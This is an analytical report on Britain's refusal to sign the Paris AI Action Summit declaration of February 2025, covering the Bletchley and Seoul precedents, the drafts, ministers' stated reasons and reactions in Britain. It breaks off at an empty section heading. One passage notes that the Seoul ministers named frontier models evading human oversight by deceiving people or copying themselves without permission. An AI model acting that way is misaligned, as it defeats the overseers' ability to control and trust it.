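# The UK's refusal to sign the Paris AI Action Summit declaration, February 2025

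## The Paris declaration and Britain's record at AI summits before February 2025

On 11 February 2025 the United Kingdom and the United States declined to sign the leaders' declaration of the AI Action Summit, an international meeting in Paris on artificial intelligence. Fifty-eight countries signed, including China, India and all 27 members of the European Union. The British government objected that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance (the rules, standards and institutions for AI that countries agree on) and dealt too lightly with national security, as the BBC reported in *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

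The refusal surprised people because Britain had started this series of summits fifteen months earlier and had signed the main statements at both previous meetings.

### Bletchley Park and Seoul

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government convened the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It focused narrowly on "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. Twenty-eight countries, including Britain, the United States and China, agreed on a joint text with the EU, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They recognised that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They set out to build a shared body of scientific evidence about the risks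 and to develop policies in each country in proportion to those risks, accepting that national approaches might differ.

On the second day, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the countries backed a scientific report on frontier AI under Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist. A smaller group of governments and companies agreed that states should help to test new models before release. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, to do such testing. Some participants wanted to go further by turning the companies' voluntary commitments into law or by presuming a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe. The participants put off those ideas to the next two summits, in Korea and France.

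Britain co-chaired the second summit with the Republic of Korea in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, by which time the agenda had already begun to widen. In the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the leaders of the EU and ten countries, including Britain and the United States, described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals". They also supported gender and linguistic diversity, environmentally sustainable technology, and cooperation through the United Nations.

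The next day ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed on a second and much more specific text, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They said a frontier model could pose "severe risks" by helping non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons, or by evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work out the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the summit in France. Britain signed, and Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, promised that "we will collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". China took part in person, but the list of signatories in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* does not include it. Sixteen AI companies also made "Frontier AI Safety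 Commitments" in Seoul, and those without a published safety framework promised to produce one before Paris.

By the middle of 2024, Britain had signed up to a detailed safety programme with Paris as its deadline, as well as a good deal of language about inclusion, sustainability and the UN. If the words "inclusive" and "sustainable" were a difficulty for Britain in February 2025, they had not stopped it from signing in Seoul nine months earlier, though the government had since changed from Conservative to Labour.

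### What the Paris declaration contains

France and India co-chaired the third summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It drew more than 1,000 people, compared with about 150 at Bletchley. The French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* presented the new aim as scientific foundations, solutions and standards for "more sustainable AI" in the public interest. France also sought investment, and announced commitments of more than €109 billion for its AI sector. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, judged that the format served this purpose but made consensus much harder to reach.

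The declaration, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), reflects the change. It has six numbered paragraphs.

The first two are a preamble. The signatories tie AI to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and to closing "digital divides", or gaps in access to digital technology. They name science, solutions (with a focus on open AI models) and policy standards as their principles, and they stress the urgent need to help developing countries build their own AI capacity.

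Paragraph 3 is the longest. After a nod to existing work at the UN, UNESCO, the African Union, the OECD, the Council of Europe, the EU, the G7 and the G20, it sets out six priorities:

- wider access to AI;
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy;
- innovation, without concentration of the market in a few firms;
- uses of AI that are good for work, labour markets and growth;
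- AI that is sustainable "for people and the planet";
- closer coordination in international governance.

The most substantial of the declaration's three initiatives is a "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator", which is to support shared data, models, computing power, auditing and training for public benefit. Its nine founding members are Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. On energy, the signatories note that a summit had discussed the subject for the first time, and they welcome an observatory of AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency. On work, they recognise a need to improve shared knowledge of AI's effects on jobs, through a network of observatories. None of these initiatives is onerous, and Britain did support a separate Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI, which the hosts announced at the same summit. France and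 two UN agencies lead the coalition, according to *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025), by the climate events organiser Climate Action.

Paragraph 4 is about international governance. The signatories call for "a global reflection" that includes safety, sustainable development, innovation, international law, human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity, consumer protection and intellectual property. They reaffirm a commitment to start a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Both are UN processes from the Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly had already adopted. The signatories also promise to align existing efforts and avoid duplication. The paragraph does not set a timetable or divide the work among the many bodies listed in paragraph 3.

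An earlier draft was slightly firmer on governance. In the version that the Council of the European Union circulated on 7 February under the same title, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the participants had "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". The version signed on 11 February dropped that sentence, and the signatories only took note of discussions in international forums. A map of who does what would have been modest, but it was the closest the text came to practical detail on the subject.

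The declaration covers safety in three sentences in paragraph 5. The signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, "note the voluntary commitments launched there", and promise to keep addressing the risks of AI to "information integrity" (roughly, the reliability of what people read and see) and to continue work on transparency. The risk to information integrity is the only one the declaration names. It does not mention frontier models, biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, or the severe-risk thresholds that ministers in Seoul had hoped to put forward by the Paris summit. The English text uses "secure" twice but never uses "security".

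The declaration's last paragraph lists coming events at which the signatories intend to follow up, including a summit in Kigali, a UNESCO forum in Thailand, the 2025 World AI Conference in China and the UN's AI for Good summit.

A footnote to the title restricts the declaration to "civil applications and use of AI only" and presents this as a continuation of what earlier summits had done. Signatories therefore took no position on military AI by signing. The footnote's account of earlier practice is fair. The British chair's summary of Bletchley records that military use was not the main subject on either day, and the Seoul ministers confined their central passage on risk management to "commercially or publicly available" frontier models. But neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the two Seoul texts contain an express exclusion like the one in Paris.

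The footnote excludes military uses of AI, but the declaration could still have covered national security threats from civil models, such as a terrorist misusing one to design a pathogen. The Seoul ministers dealt with exactly that case in a text about commercial and public systems. The footnote was already in the version of 7 February, but it is missing from the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), so anyone who relies on that copy will not know that the limit exists.

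### Legal status

The declaration is not binding. The European Commission had explained that it would be a "non-binding instrument", according to a note from the Council of the European Union (2025) to member states. According to the same note, the Council authorised the Commission to negotiate on 2 December 2024, and the Commission submitted what it called the final version on 4 February 2025, a week before the summit closed. All the member states had approved it by the evening of 6 February, according to the Council's *End of Written Procedure* (2025).

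Signing therefore did not require a government to pass a law, spend money or meet a deadline. Even the public-interest platform was optional. Italy voted for the declaration but attached a statement reserving its right to decide later whether to join the platform, because "there are not enough details about it available to date". Like Britain, Italy found part of the text lacking in detail, but its statement shows that a government could record such a doubt and still sign.

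A signature carried political weight because it publicly endorsed the six priorities and the UN as a place to discuss AI governance.

### How many countries signed

Reports put the number of signatories at 58, 60 or 61, partly because the French presidency published differing lists. Its first English release, of 11 February, has 73 numbered signatories. The first 58 lines are countries, but Estonia appears twice and Cambodia is missing. The other fifteen are organisations, including the UN, the OECD, the AI company Hugging Face and the Paris university Sciences Po. The French version of the same date, *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), has a corrected list of 58 countries, followed by the European Union and the African Union Commission, for a total of 60 entries.

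Other counts from the time agree with the corrected list. The regulatory news service MLex reported 58 countries plus the EU and the African Union Commission at 14:08 GMT on 11 February, in *Global 'sustainable, inclusive AI' declaration signed by China but not UK or US* (2025). It gave the same figure at 19:36 in *UK just 'didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says* (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2025). So did a Canadian government release that the newswire CNW (2025) carried on 12 February. The BBC's "60 countries" appears to count the two bodies as countries.

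On the day Britain refused to sign, the declaration had 60 signatories: 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. The French presidency had indicated that more countries might sign in the hours after the event, as Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters. On 13 February Climate Action counted 61 countries plus the same two bodies, 63 in all, but did not name the three new countries. CSIS wrote of "61 countries and regional blocs", which matches neither total and is probably a loose version of the later one.

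Of the 28 countries that backed the Bletchley Declaration, 22 were on the 12 February list of Paris signatories. The six missing were Britain, the United States, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. Absence from the list is weak evidence that a country refused to sign, and some of the last four may have been among the late signatories. Britain and the United States stood out because the other five members of the G7 all signed.

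### British policy on the eve of the summit

By the summit, Keir Starmer's Labour government had been in office for seven months and had two AI policies at very different stages. The more advanced policy focused on economic growth. In the government's first months, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary and head of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), commissioned an "AI Opportunities Action Plan" from Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur with close ties to the technology industry who also advised the prime minister. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* describes AI as central to the government's hopes for its five "missions", above all economic growth. The government published the plan on 13 January 2025, four weeks before the summit. Many of its fifty recommendations were about data centres, public computing capacity, access to data, skills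 and the use of AI in public services.

The other policy, a law on AI, had made little progress. In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Several participants at Bletchley had suggested something similar, giving legal force to commitments that companies had so far made voluntarily. After winning the election that July, the government repeated the aim in the King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's programme for Parliament, but the accompanying list of bills did not include one on AI. Ministers had still not published a draft when the Paris summit opened.

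Starmer chose not to go to Paris, and Kyle went instead, as The Independent reported in *UK and US have refused to sign 'inclusive' AI declaration at summit*. The prime minister's spokesman told journalists that Britain had "worked with the French throughout this process".

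## The refusal and the reasons ministers gave, February to July 2025

For seven months before the Paris summit, a working group on AI governance tried to find points of consensus and draw a "cartography" of the field. It brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups, according to *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by its Indian and French co-chairs, Singh and Verdier. The declaration contains no such map. Negotiators added a sentence referring to one and removed the reference within a fortnight. No other sentence in the main text changed much in that time.

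### The drafts, 30 January to 11 February

The declaration had once been longer. The French Ministry of Labour's *Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work* (2025), a summit document for companies, quotes an opening that commits the declaration's signatories "to promote social justice". That phrase is not in the signed version, so the ministry was probably quoting an earlier draft. *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show* (Hersey, 2025) reported on 4 February that the organisers appeared to be lowering their ambitions again on human rights, job protections, the environment and global governance.

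The declaration's wording was nearly final by 30 January. In the week before the summit, the AI news site Transformer published a draft of that date in its article *Leaked*. The draft's main text matches the signed declaration word for word, except that the number of participating countries was still blank.

A sentence about mapping AI governance was absent from the 30 January draft of the AI Action Summit statement, appeared in the version the EU circulated on 7 February, and was gone by 11 February, when the January wording returned. Otherwise, the final statement only filled in the number of countries and added two footnotes, one listing the founding members of the public-interest platform and the other citing a UN summit on the information society. The drafts do not show who wanted the sentence added or removed.

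The EU's timetable left little room for larger changes. The Council of the European Union opened its written procedure on 5 February, extended it twice and closed it at 19:09 Brussels time on Thursday 6 February. Small edits were evidently still possible afterwards, since the EU signed without the mapping sentence. A new passage on national security would have been harder to add, because the Commission would probably have had to take it back to 27 governments over a weekend. If Britain wanted such a passage, it needed to get it agreed in January, and none of the three published versions contains any trace of one.

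Before the summit began, at least one British specialist had suggested that the UK refuse to sign. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK's AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that the draft contained nothing concrete about technical research or government testing of AI systems. He also thought that signing it would not be in the interests of the new US administration, and that in that case "the UK should strongly consider also declining to sign". Ministers later made a similar complaint about the declaration's substance, but denied that they had refused in order to stay close to Washington.

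### Vance's speech and the American objections

On 10 February it was still unclear whether the United States would support the statement, according to a Reuters report in Allwork.Space's *Paris AI Summit Raises Concerns Over Job Losses, Workforce Impact* (2025). Vice President JD Vance addressed the summit the next morning, moments after Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for "collective, global efforts" on governance and standards.

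Vance told the delegates that he would talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, which had been the theme of the first summit. He made four points (transcript in Vance, 2025, *Remarks*). First, he said American AI would remain the world's "gold standard" and the United States would be the partner of choice for other countries. Second, excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Third, AI had to stay free of ideological bias and could not become a tool of "authoritarian censorship". Fourth, the administration would pursue growth in AI that benefited workers.

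Most of Vance's specific complaints were about EU law. He criticised the Digital Services Act, which governs online content, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, for burdening American companies. He said that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments tightening the rules on its technology firms. But he did ask for "international regulatory regimes" that would foster AI rather than strangle it. He also warned against partnerships with authoritarian regimes that export cheap, subsidised technology. Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, took this as a reference to China, which had just agreed to the declaration.

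None of these points is an objection to a particular line of the declaration, and the public evidence of such objections is second-hand. The Times, in a report that Storyfa reposted, wrote that the United States had pushed to remove language about "open, inclusive, transparent [and] ethical" AI, about sustainability "for people and the planet", and about "taking into account international frameworks". CSIS similarly wrote that the Americans disliked the text's multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. All the phrases The Times listed were in the draft of 30 January and remained in the final declaration. If the Americans did ask for those changes after January, the French hosts did not make them.

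Britain's stated objection was almost the opposite of Washington's. London said the declaration had too little practical content on global governance, while Washington reportedly thought it had too much multilateralism. The think tank CSIS concluded that the two countries refused "for very different reasons". But its evidence for Britain's reasons was the government's own statement to the Financial Times, and CSIS had not tested that explanation.

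### What Number 10 and ministers said

The government's explanation became more specific during 11 February. At first Number 10 would not comment on "live" discussions in Paris. The prime minister's spokesman said only that Britain would sign up to initiatives "that are in the UK's national interests", according to LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders’ declaration at AI summit* (2025), a Press Association report published at 13:54. Downing Street also said it "hadn't been able to agree all parts of the leaders' declaration", but did not say which parts, as the Pakistani newspaper Dawn noted, citing the BBC.

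Three hours later, a Number 10 spokesman gave a fuller answer, reported in LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025), published at 16:54. He said the declaration "did not reflect the UK's policy positions on opportunity and security", did not offer enough "practical clarity on global governance", and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security and the challenge AI poses to it". He rejected any link to the American decision: "This isn't about the US. This is about our own national interest". Asked whether the government was worried about upsetting France, he said no.

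Feryal Clark, the minister for AI, was vaguer that evening. She told Figueiredo and Hersey that "there were areas within the agreement that we didn't quite agree with".

The following morning, Sky News asked Alex Norris, the communities minister, whether Britain had sided with the new US administration. He said no, and added, "We make decisions based on what's best for the British people." His answer, as reported in LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration was 'based on what's best'* (2025), included no objection to the declaration's text.

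On 12 February a member of the House of Lords asked what the government thought of the declaration and whether it intended to suggest amendments. Lord Vallance, the science minister, replied on 26 February. His answer appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a web page that republishes parliamentary records. He wrote that Britain "agreed with much" of the declaration, repeated the two complaints about governance and national security almost word for word, and did not address the question about amendments.

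Clark gave a different account on 7 March, when an MP asked about the effect on Britain's reputation. In Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence: International Cooperation* (2025), she wrote that Britain had "worked hard to agree text" that balanced opportunity with security, "but unfortunately we were not able to reach agreement on all parts". She did not cite practical clarity or global governance as a problem. Number 10 had presented the refusal mainly as a judgement on a finished document, while Clark described a failed negotiation. The two accounts are compatible, but hers implies that British officials had proposed wording and failed to get it accepted.

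On 29 April, Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat, asked why Britain had not signed and "which words the Government wanted removing". Vallance said he was "very happy to write" to her with "the precise details", according to the record of the debate in Parallel Parliament (2025). His offer suggests that there were precise details to give. It is also hard to reconcile with the two official reasons, which both concern things missing from the declaration. Deleting words would not have fixed either problem, yet Vallance did not correct her premise. He was replying quickly in the chamber, so his answer is weak evidence. A letter giving the details he offered would be far better evidence of what Britain objected to than anything ministers said in public.

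The question came up again on 7 July, when the Conservative Earl of Effingham asked why the government had refused to sign (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence: News Media*, 2025). Baroness Twycross, answering for the government, also promised to write. Her letter of 24 July (Twycross, 2025) repeats the February explanation that Britain agreed with much of the text but thought it lacked practical clarity on governance and said too little about the harder questions of national security. She did not identify any disputed wording. Twycross was the minister for gambling and heritage, in a different department from the one responsible for AI, and she seems to have been using a standard government line.

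That line barely changed in more than five months. The government used the word "opportunity" less consistently. On 11 February Number 10 said that the declaration failed to reflect British policy on opportunity as well as security, but its two detailed reasons explained only the objection on security. Clark used the word again in March, also without giving an example. Vallance's written answer and the Twycross letter omit it. If Britain thought some passage would hold back growth or investment, the government did not identify it in any of these statements.

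### What Britain did sign in Paris

Ministers also pointed out that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit. The government told the BBC on 11 February that these included ones on sustainability and cybersecurity. In an answer in March, Clark added a third, on "the impact of AI on the workforce". Twycross later named only the first two.

An article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*, appears to contradict them. It reports that Britain and the United States signed none of the three policy statements it describes: the leaders' declaration, a text on labour and a text on military AI.

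The cybersecurity claim is easy to confirm. On 7 February, four days before the refusal, the French national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, published a joint risk analysis for the summit, *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025). It lists agencies from 18 other countries as co-signatories, including Britain's National Cyber Security Centre but no American agency. The document gives technical guidance on protecting AI systems from attacks, such as tampering with training data or extracting confidential information from a model. The agencies note that AI already makes some cyberattacks easier, but they deliberately leave offensive uses of AI to other publications.

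Britain also backed the Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI. The French Ministry of Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) lists the United Kingdom among ten governments supporting it, and the Norwegian government's *Norway joins international coalition for sustainable AI* also lists Britain. The United States is not one of the ten. Any US objection to the word "sustainable" did not stop Britain from joining the coalition on the same day it refused to sign the declaration.

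Clark's claim about the workforce is harder to support. Companies make the commitments in the summit's pledge on AI at work, and the French Ministry of Labour left space for the logos of "companies and organisations" as first signatories. More than 70 employers signed, according to UNI Global Union's *Trustworthy AI pledge shows employer support for collective bargaining* (2025). The summit also launched a voluntary network of observatories on AI and work, run by the International Labour Organization and the OECD. A British research body, the Institute for the Future of Work, belongs to a group of laboratories inside that network, according to Kumar's *AI@Work Labs* (2026). The institute has received some government funding, but its membership is not a government signature. Clark may have meant the network or some other text on work, but neither the pledge nor Kumar's report contains a list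 of governments that would support her claim.

The DeepLearning.AI article is therefore right about the declaration but misleading about what Britain did in Paris overall. It leaves out the cybersecurity document and the sustainability coalition, and its description of the labour text closely resembles the company pledge, which was not aimed at governments. The article also reports that 26 countries supported the military AI text and Britain did not. This does not conflict with ministers' statements, since Clark never claimed that Britain had supported it.

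### How well the two reasons fit the declaration

The government's complaint about governance accurately describes the declaration, which sets no timetable and does not divide up the work. The defence think tank RUSI made a similar criticism in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, calling the leaked text "a vague, fluffy document" without firm commitments. The mapping sentence was dropped just before the summit, which also supports the government's case.

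The lack of practical clarity is less convincing as a reason for refusing. A vague, non-binding declaration commits its signatories to very little, and Italy had approved the text despite a similar doubt. Ministers also did not say what practical clarity would have looked like. They could have wanted a smaller role for the UN, a larger one for the OECD, or just a timetable. Clark's answer of 7 March does not clarify this, since the bodies through which she said Britain was working (the G7, the G20, the OECD, the UN and the Council of Europe) all appear in the declaration.

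The complaint about national security is stronger, and the footnote limiting the declaration to civil uses of AI does not answer it. Number 10 spoke of the challenge that AI "poses to" national security. That phrase fits terrorists or hostile states exploiting a civil model, but would be an odd way to describe the armed forces' own use of AI. The footnote would have been a good answer if the government had been complaining about the absence of military AI. Britain had signed earlier summit texts that were also limited to civil uses, but those texts had no express exclusion, and the Seoul ministers still covered the misuse of civil models to make weapons.

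The best case for the government goes further than the reasons ministers gave. The Paris text left out the severe-risk thresholds that governments had planned in Seoul, and it did not mention testing models, the main work of Britain's own institute. Signing could have looked like agreeing to drop both, and refusing was one of the few ways to object that other governments would notice. On this view, the declaration's lack of obligations supports the refusal, because signing would have done little except endorse the new direction.

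Yet ministers hardly used this argument. Neither the two written answers nor the Twycross letter mentions the Seoul thresholds, frontier models or biological weapons. If the government had refused on those grounds, it would have had good reason to say so, particularly when critics were accusing it of abandoning AI safety. Officials may have preferred not to embarrass France, which ministers repeatedly described as a very close partner. Another possibility is that security was a real concern but not the deciding one. The gap in the declaration explains why Britain might have been unhappy with the text, but not why it refused to sign when France, Germany, Canada, Japan and South Korea, which had all backed the Bletchley Declaration, accepted the same omission.

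## Criticism and support in Britain

Campaign groups in Britain began to criticise the refusal on 11 February 2025, some before Number 10 had explained it in full. Defenders of the decision included a business group that wanted closer ties with American companies and campaigners who wanted much stricter controls on AI.

### Britain's reputation

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, made one of the most widely reported criticisms. In *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), the charity's head of AI, Andrew Dudfield, said the government risked undercutting its "hard-won credibility as a world leader" on safe, ethical and trustworthy AI. He was particularly worried about AI-generated misinformation, and objected that ministers were letting technology companies decide how to define, label and handle it.

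Information integrity is the one risk the declaration names, which helps to explain why Full Fact valued a text that many safety campaigners thought worthless. But the signatories only promised to keep addressing that risk, so signing would not have fixed the patchwork of domestic policies that Dudfield complained about. His point about reputation is stronger, because a signature on a non-binding text is mainly a public signal.

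Mike Bracken, a founding partner of the consultancy Public Digital, told the trade magazine Computer Weekly that institutions and money were "far more important than the communique". His examples included the sustainability coalition, which Britain did join.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who co-chairs the all-party parliamentary group on AI, raised the question of reputation in the House of Lords on 29 April. He had discussed the refusal on Chatham House's podcast *Independent Thinking* (2025) three days after the summit. He asked the government how anyone could be confident that a future AI bill would require AI to be open, inclusive, transparent and safe when it had not signed a declaration containing those words. He said Britain had hosted the Bletchley summit and signed the Seoul text, and asked whether it was "now going backwards".

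Lord Vallance replied that it was "most certainly not going backwards", according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 29th April 2025* (2025). He cited the AI Security Institute, which he said had driven much of this work across the world, was linked to similar units abroad, and published its work, including its methods.

Vallance had a point, because a government that can test models itself has a practical influence on safety that signing the declaration would not have given it. But Clement-Jones had asked what the law would require of AI, which an institute that tests models does not decide. Technical expertise also does not reassure other governments that Britain will join them in common statements. An MP asked for an assessment of the refusal's effect on Britain's reputation, but Feryal Clark's answer of 7 March, recorded on Parallel Parliament, did not include one. The critics did not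 name any government or company that trusted Britain less because of the refusal.

### An objection that was hard to find

Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint what exactly in that statement the government disagrees with".

On 10 February, Birtwistle's institute had called the declaration "not strong enough", according to UKTN's *Paris AI summit declaration ‘not strong enough’ says Lovelace Institute* (2025). It said the text lacked the safety commitments of earlier summits and contained no tools for holding technology companies accountable for harm. Birtwistle still could not tell which of these faults had led the government to refuse to sign.

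Lawyers at the firm Pinsent Masons wrote in *Paris AI summit signals pivot from safety to adoption* that some people might see the lack of a clear explanation for the refusal as undermining any British claim to be the standard-bearer for trustworthy AI. They doubted that policy had changed much, however, because the government still planned legal guardrails for the most powerful systems. They thought the refusal was perhaps more of a signal to markets and trade partners.

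The two reasons Number 10 gave only partly answer this criticism, because they don't specify what wording Britain would have accepted. Jeni Tennison, executive director of the non-profit Connected by Data, told Computer Weekly it was unclear whether Britain objected to any particular part of the text or was "simply trying to stay on the good side of Trump and US investors".

### The charge of following Washington

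Three Oxford academics, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, stated the suspicion more firmly in *The Paris AI Summit*, a blog post of 13 February. They wrote that the refusal appeared to be driven by "strategic alignment with the US" and by an existing preference for less precautionary regulation than the EU's. This was an inference, since they quoted no British official and cited no evidence of how the government had reached its decision. Most of their post is about Vance's speech.

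A Labour MP who spoke anonymously on the day came closer to giving a reason. "I think we have little strategic room but to be downstream of US," the MP said in The Guardian's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI* (2025). In a longer quotation in an earlier version of the article, the MP saw a real risk that OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic would stop giving the British institute access to their latest models, given how "hands-off" President Trump was becoming. The MP argued that Britain would do better to build up its ability to regulate than to keep pushing for regulation.

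On this argument, staying close to Washington could protect Britain's safety work. The argument also weakens Vallance's later reply, because the institute he relied on needed the cooperation of American companies. But the MP was describing Britain's options and did not claim to know why ministers had refused to sign. The feared loss of access had not happened by February 2026, when Kanishka Narayan, Clark's successor as AI minister, said the institute's access to unreleased models was "unparalleled globally". It is impossible to say whether the refusal in Paris had anything to do with that.

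The government rejected the charge. Keir Starmer's spokesperson told reporters that they were "not aware of the US reasons or position" on the declaration, according to The Guardian. That is hard to accept as a full account of what the government knew, because Transformer had reported a week earlier that the United States looked unlikely to sign, and Vance had just attacked "excessive regulation" from the summit stage.

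The timing gives the government a better defence. Politico, citing unnamed sources, reported on Monday 10 February that Britain would not sign, as UKTN noted the same day. If those sources were right, Vance's speech on Tuesday cannot have prompted the decision. But Britain could have anticipated the American position, which was easy to guess from the leaked draft.

Nathan Critch and Darcy Luke, researchers at the University of Manchester, challenged the idea that Britain refused to sign to align itself with Trump. In an article for the Mile End Institute at Queen Mary University of London, they called this an "undeniably convenient narrative" and looked for domestic causes instead. They argued that British governments have alternated between trying to limit the risks of AI and trying to get as much growth from it as possible. Theresa May's 2017 industrial strategy emphasised growth. Boris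 Johnson and Rishi Sunak paid more attention to risk, with the Bletchley summit as the high point, and Starmer then moved back towards May's approach.

Their best evidence is the AI Opportunities Action Plan, published a week before Trump took office. It treats light regulation as a British strength and advises the government to preserve its advantage over "other more regulated jurisdictions". They also cite the government's wider push for deregulation, in which it forced out the chair of the competition regulator and replaced him with Doug Gurr, who had close ties to the technology industry.

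This explains well why Labour had cooled on AI regulation, but less well why it rejected this declaration. Critch and Luke wrongly write that the declaration "called for regulation". The signatories called for reflection, dialogue and better coordination, none of which threatened the action plan. Their disagreement with Tasioulas and colleagues is also narrower than it appears, because both articles accept that Britain already preferred lighter rules, and Critch and Luke conclude only that American pressure was not the sole cause.

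### Support from the AI industry

UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, "cautiously" welcomed the refusal as a sign that the government would look for more pragmatic solutions and keep open "opportunities to work closely with our US partners". Its chief executive, Tim Flagg, told the BBC that environmental responsibility mattered but questioned how to balance it with the industry's growing need for energy.

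The argument that Britain refused to sign to avoid environmental commitments does not fit the facts well. The declaration sets no limit on how much power AI may use, and Britain joined the summit's sustainability coalition.

Flagg's remark about American partners is more awkward for ministers, because he praised the refusal for a benefit Number 10 said it was not seeking. His remark shows what some businesses hoped to gain, but it is not evidence of why the government acted.

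Pinsent Masons suggested that the technology industry might also like to see "clear blue water" between Britain and the EU. But Darren Thomson of the software company Commvault told Tech Monitor that without robust regulation "we risk building AI capabilities on unstable foundations".

### The safety case for refusing

Some people who wanted strict controls on AI were also pleased that Britain refused to sign. They valued the summits as a place where governments, including China's, could discuss catastrophic risks, and they preferred no declaration to a weak one that focused on other issues.

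According to CSIS, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, called on countries not to sign. Its president, Max Tegmark, told Davies (2025), in *'Devoid of any meaning'*, that the text was a step backwards and that "this weakness led countries not to sign". The American commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, called the declaration "actively harmful". He thought Number 10 had given "the right reason to refuse", whereas the Americans had refused because of the language about diversity. Both men accepted Britain's stated reason for refusing.

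The complaint that the text was weak on safety had much wider support than the call to reject it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Sky News that the declaration's only method for achieving safety was an open and inclusive process, which he called "completely meaningless" (Carroll 2025, *Why the UK didn't sign up to global AI agreement*). David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, was more concerned with harms that AI already causes, and told Davies that the text did not deal adequately with those either.

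Opponents of the AI safety movement agreed with its supporters that signing the declaration would have meant endorsing a change of agenda. Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* argued that Britain and the United States could have "cemented the marginalization of speculative AI risks" by signing, and regretted that they had not. Tasioulas and colleagues, who also criticised the refusal, welcomed the declaration's move away from existential threats.

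Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet wrote in *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* that the refusal "can be interpreted as willingness to defend the Bletchley legacy" and to use Britain's safety expertise as a competitive advantage. As evidence, they cited Britain's stated reasons and its continued spending on the AI Security Institute and ARIA, a government agency that funds ambitious research. They hoped that Britain and the EU would form an "AI risk management bloc". The think tank RUSI published the commentary without adopting its views.

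The EU signed the declaration while drafting a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Campos and Touzet praised for its approach to managing risks. This is a problem for their interpretation, because a government could evidently sign without giving up on safety.

A few British statements support the view that the UK refused on safety grounds. On the day of the refusal, a Number 10 spokesman said the government had always been clear about the need to ensure "safety is baked into AI from the outset", according to LBC. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said that losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs", as quoted by the AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh in a RUSI commentary on the summit. Kyle's view makes a refusal on safety grounds plausible, but he was not explaining the decision in that quotation.

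Later statements mostly count against the theory that Britain refused to sign because the Paris text had abandoned what the Bletchley and Seoul summits began. Vallance had an ideal opportunity to give that reason when Clement-Jones contrasted Paris with those summits, but he talked about the institute's work instead.

Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 25 February 2026 that Bletchley was a remarkable moment of British leadership, but also "a very insular, elite conversation" about very long-term risks (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). He called the shift towards harms that people experience now "very helpful". Narayan only became a minister in September 2025, so his remarks are better evidence of later policy than of ministers' thinking at the Paris summit.

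He had just returned from the next summit, in New Delhi, where Britain endorsed the final declaration, as ThePrint (2026) reported. That text called for secure and trustworthy AI but contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). If Britain refused to sign in Paris because the text lacked firm safety commitments, it had dropped that standard by the New Delhi summit. Campos and Touzet's interpretation was reasonable in February 2025, but the government did little afterwards to confirm it.

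### Pressure from Parliament

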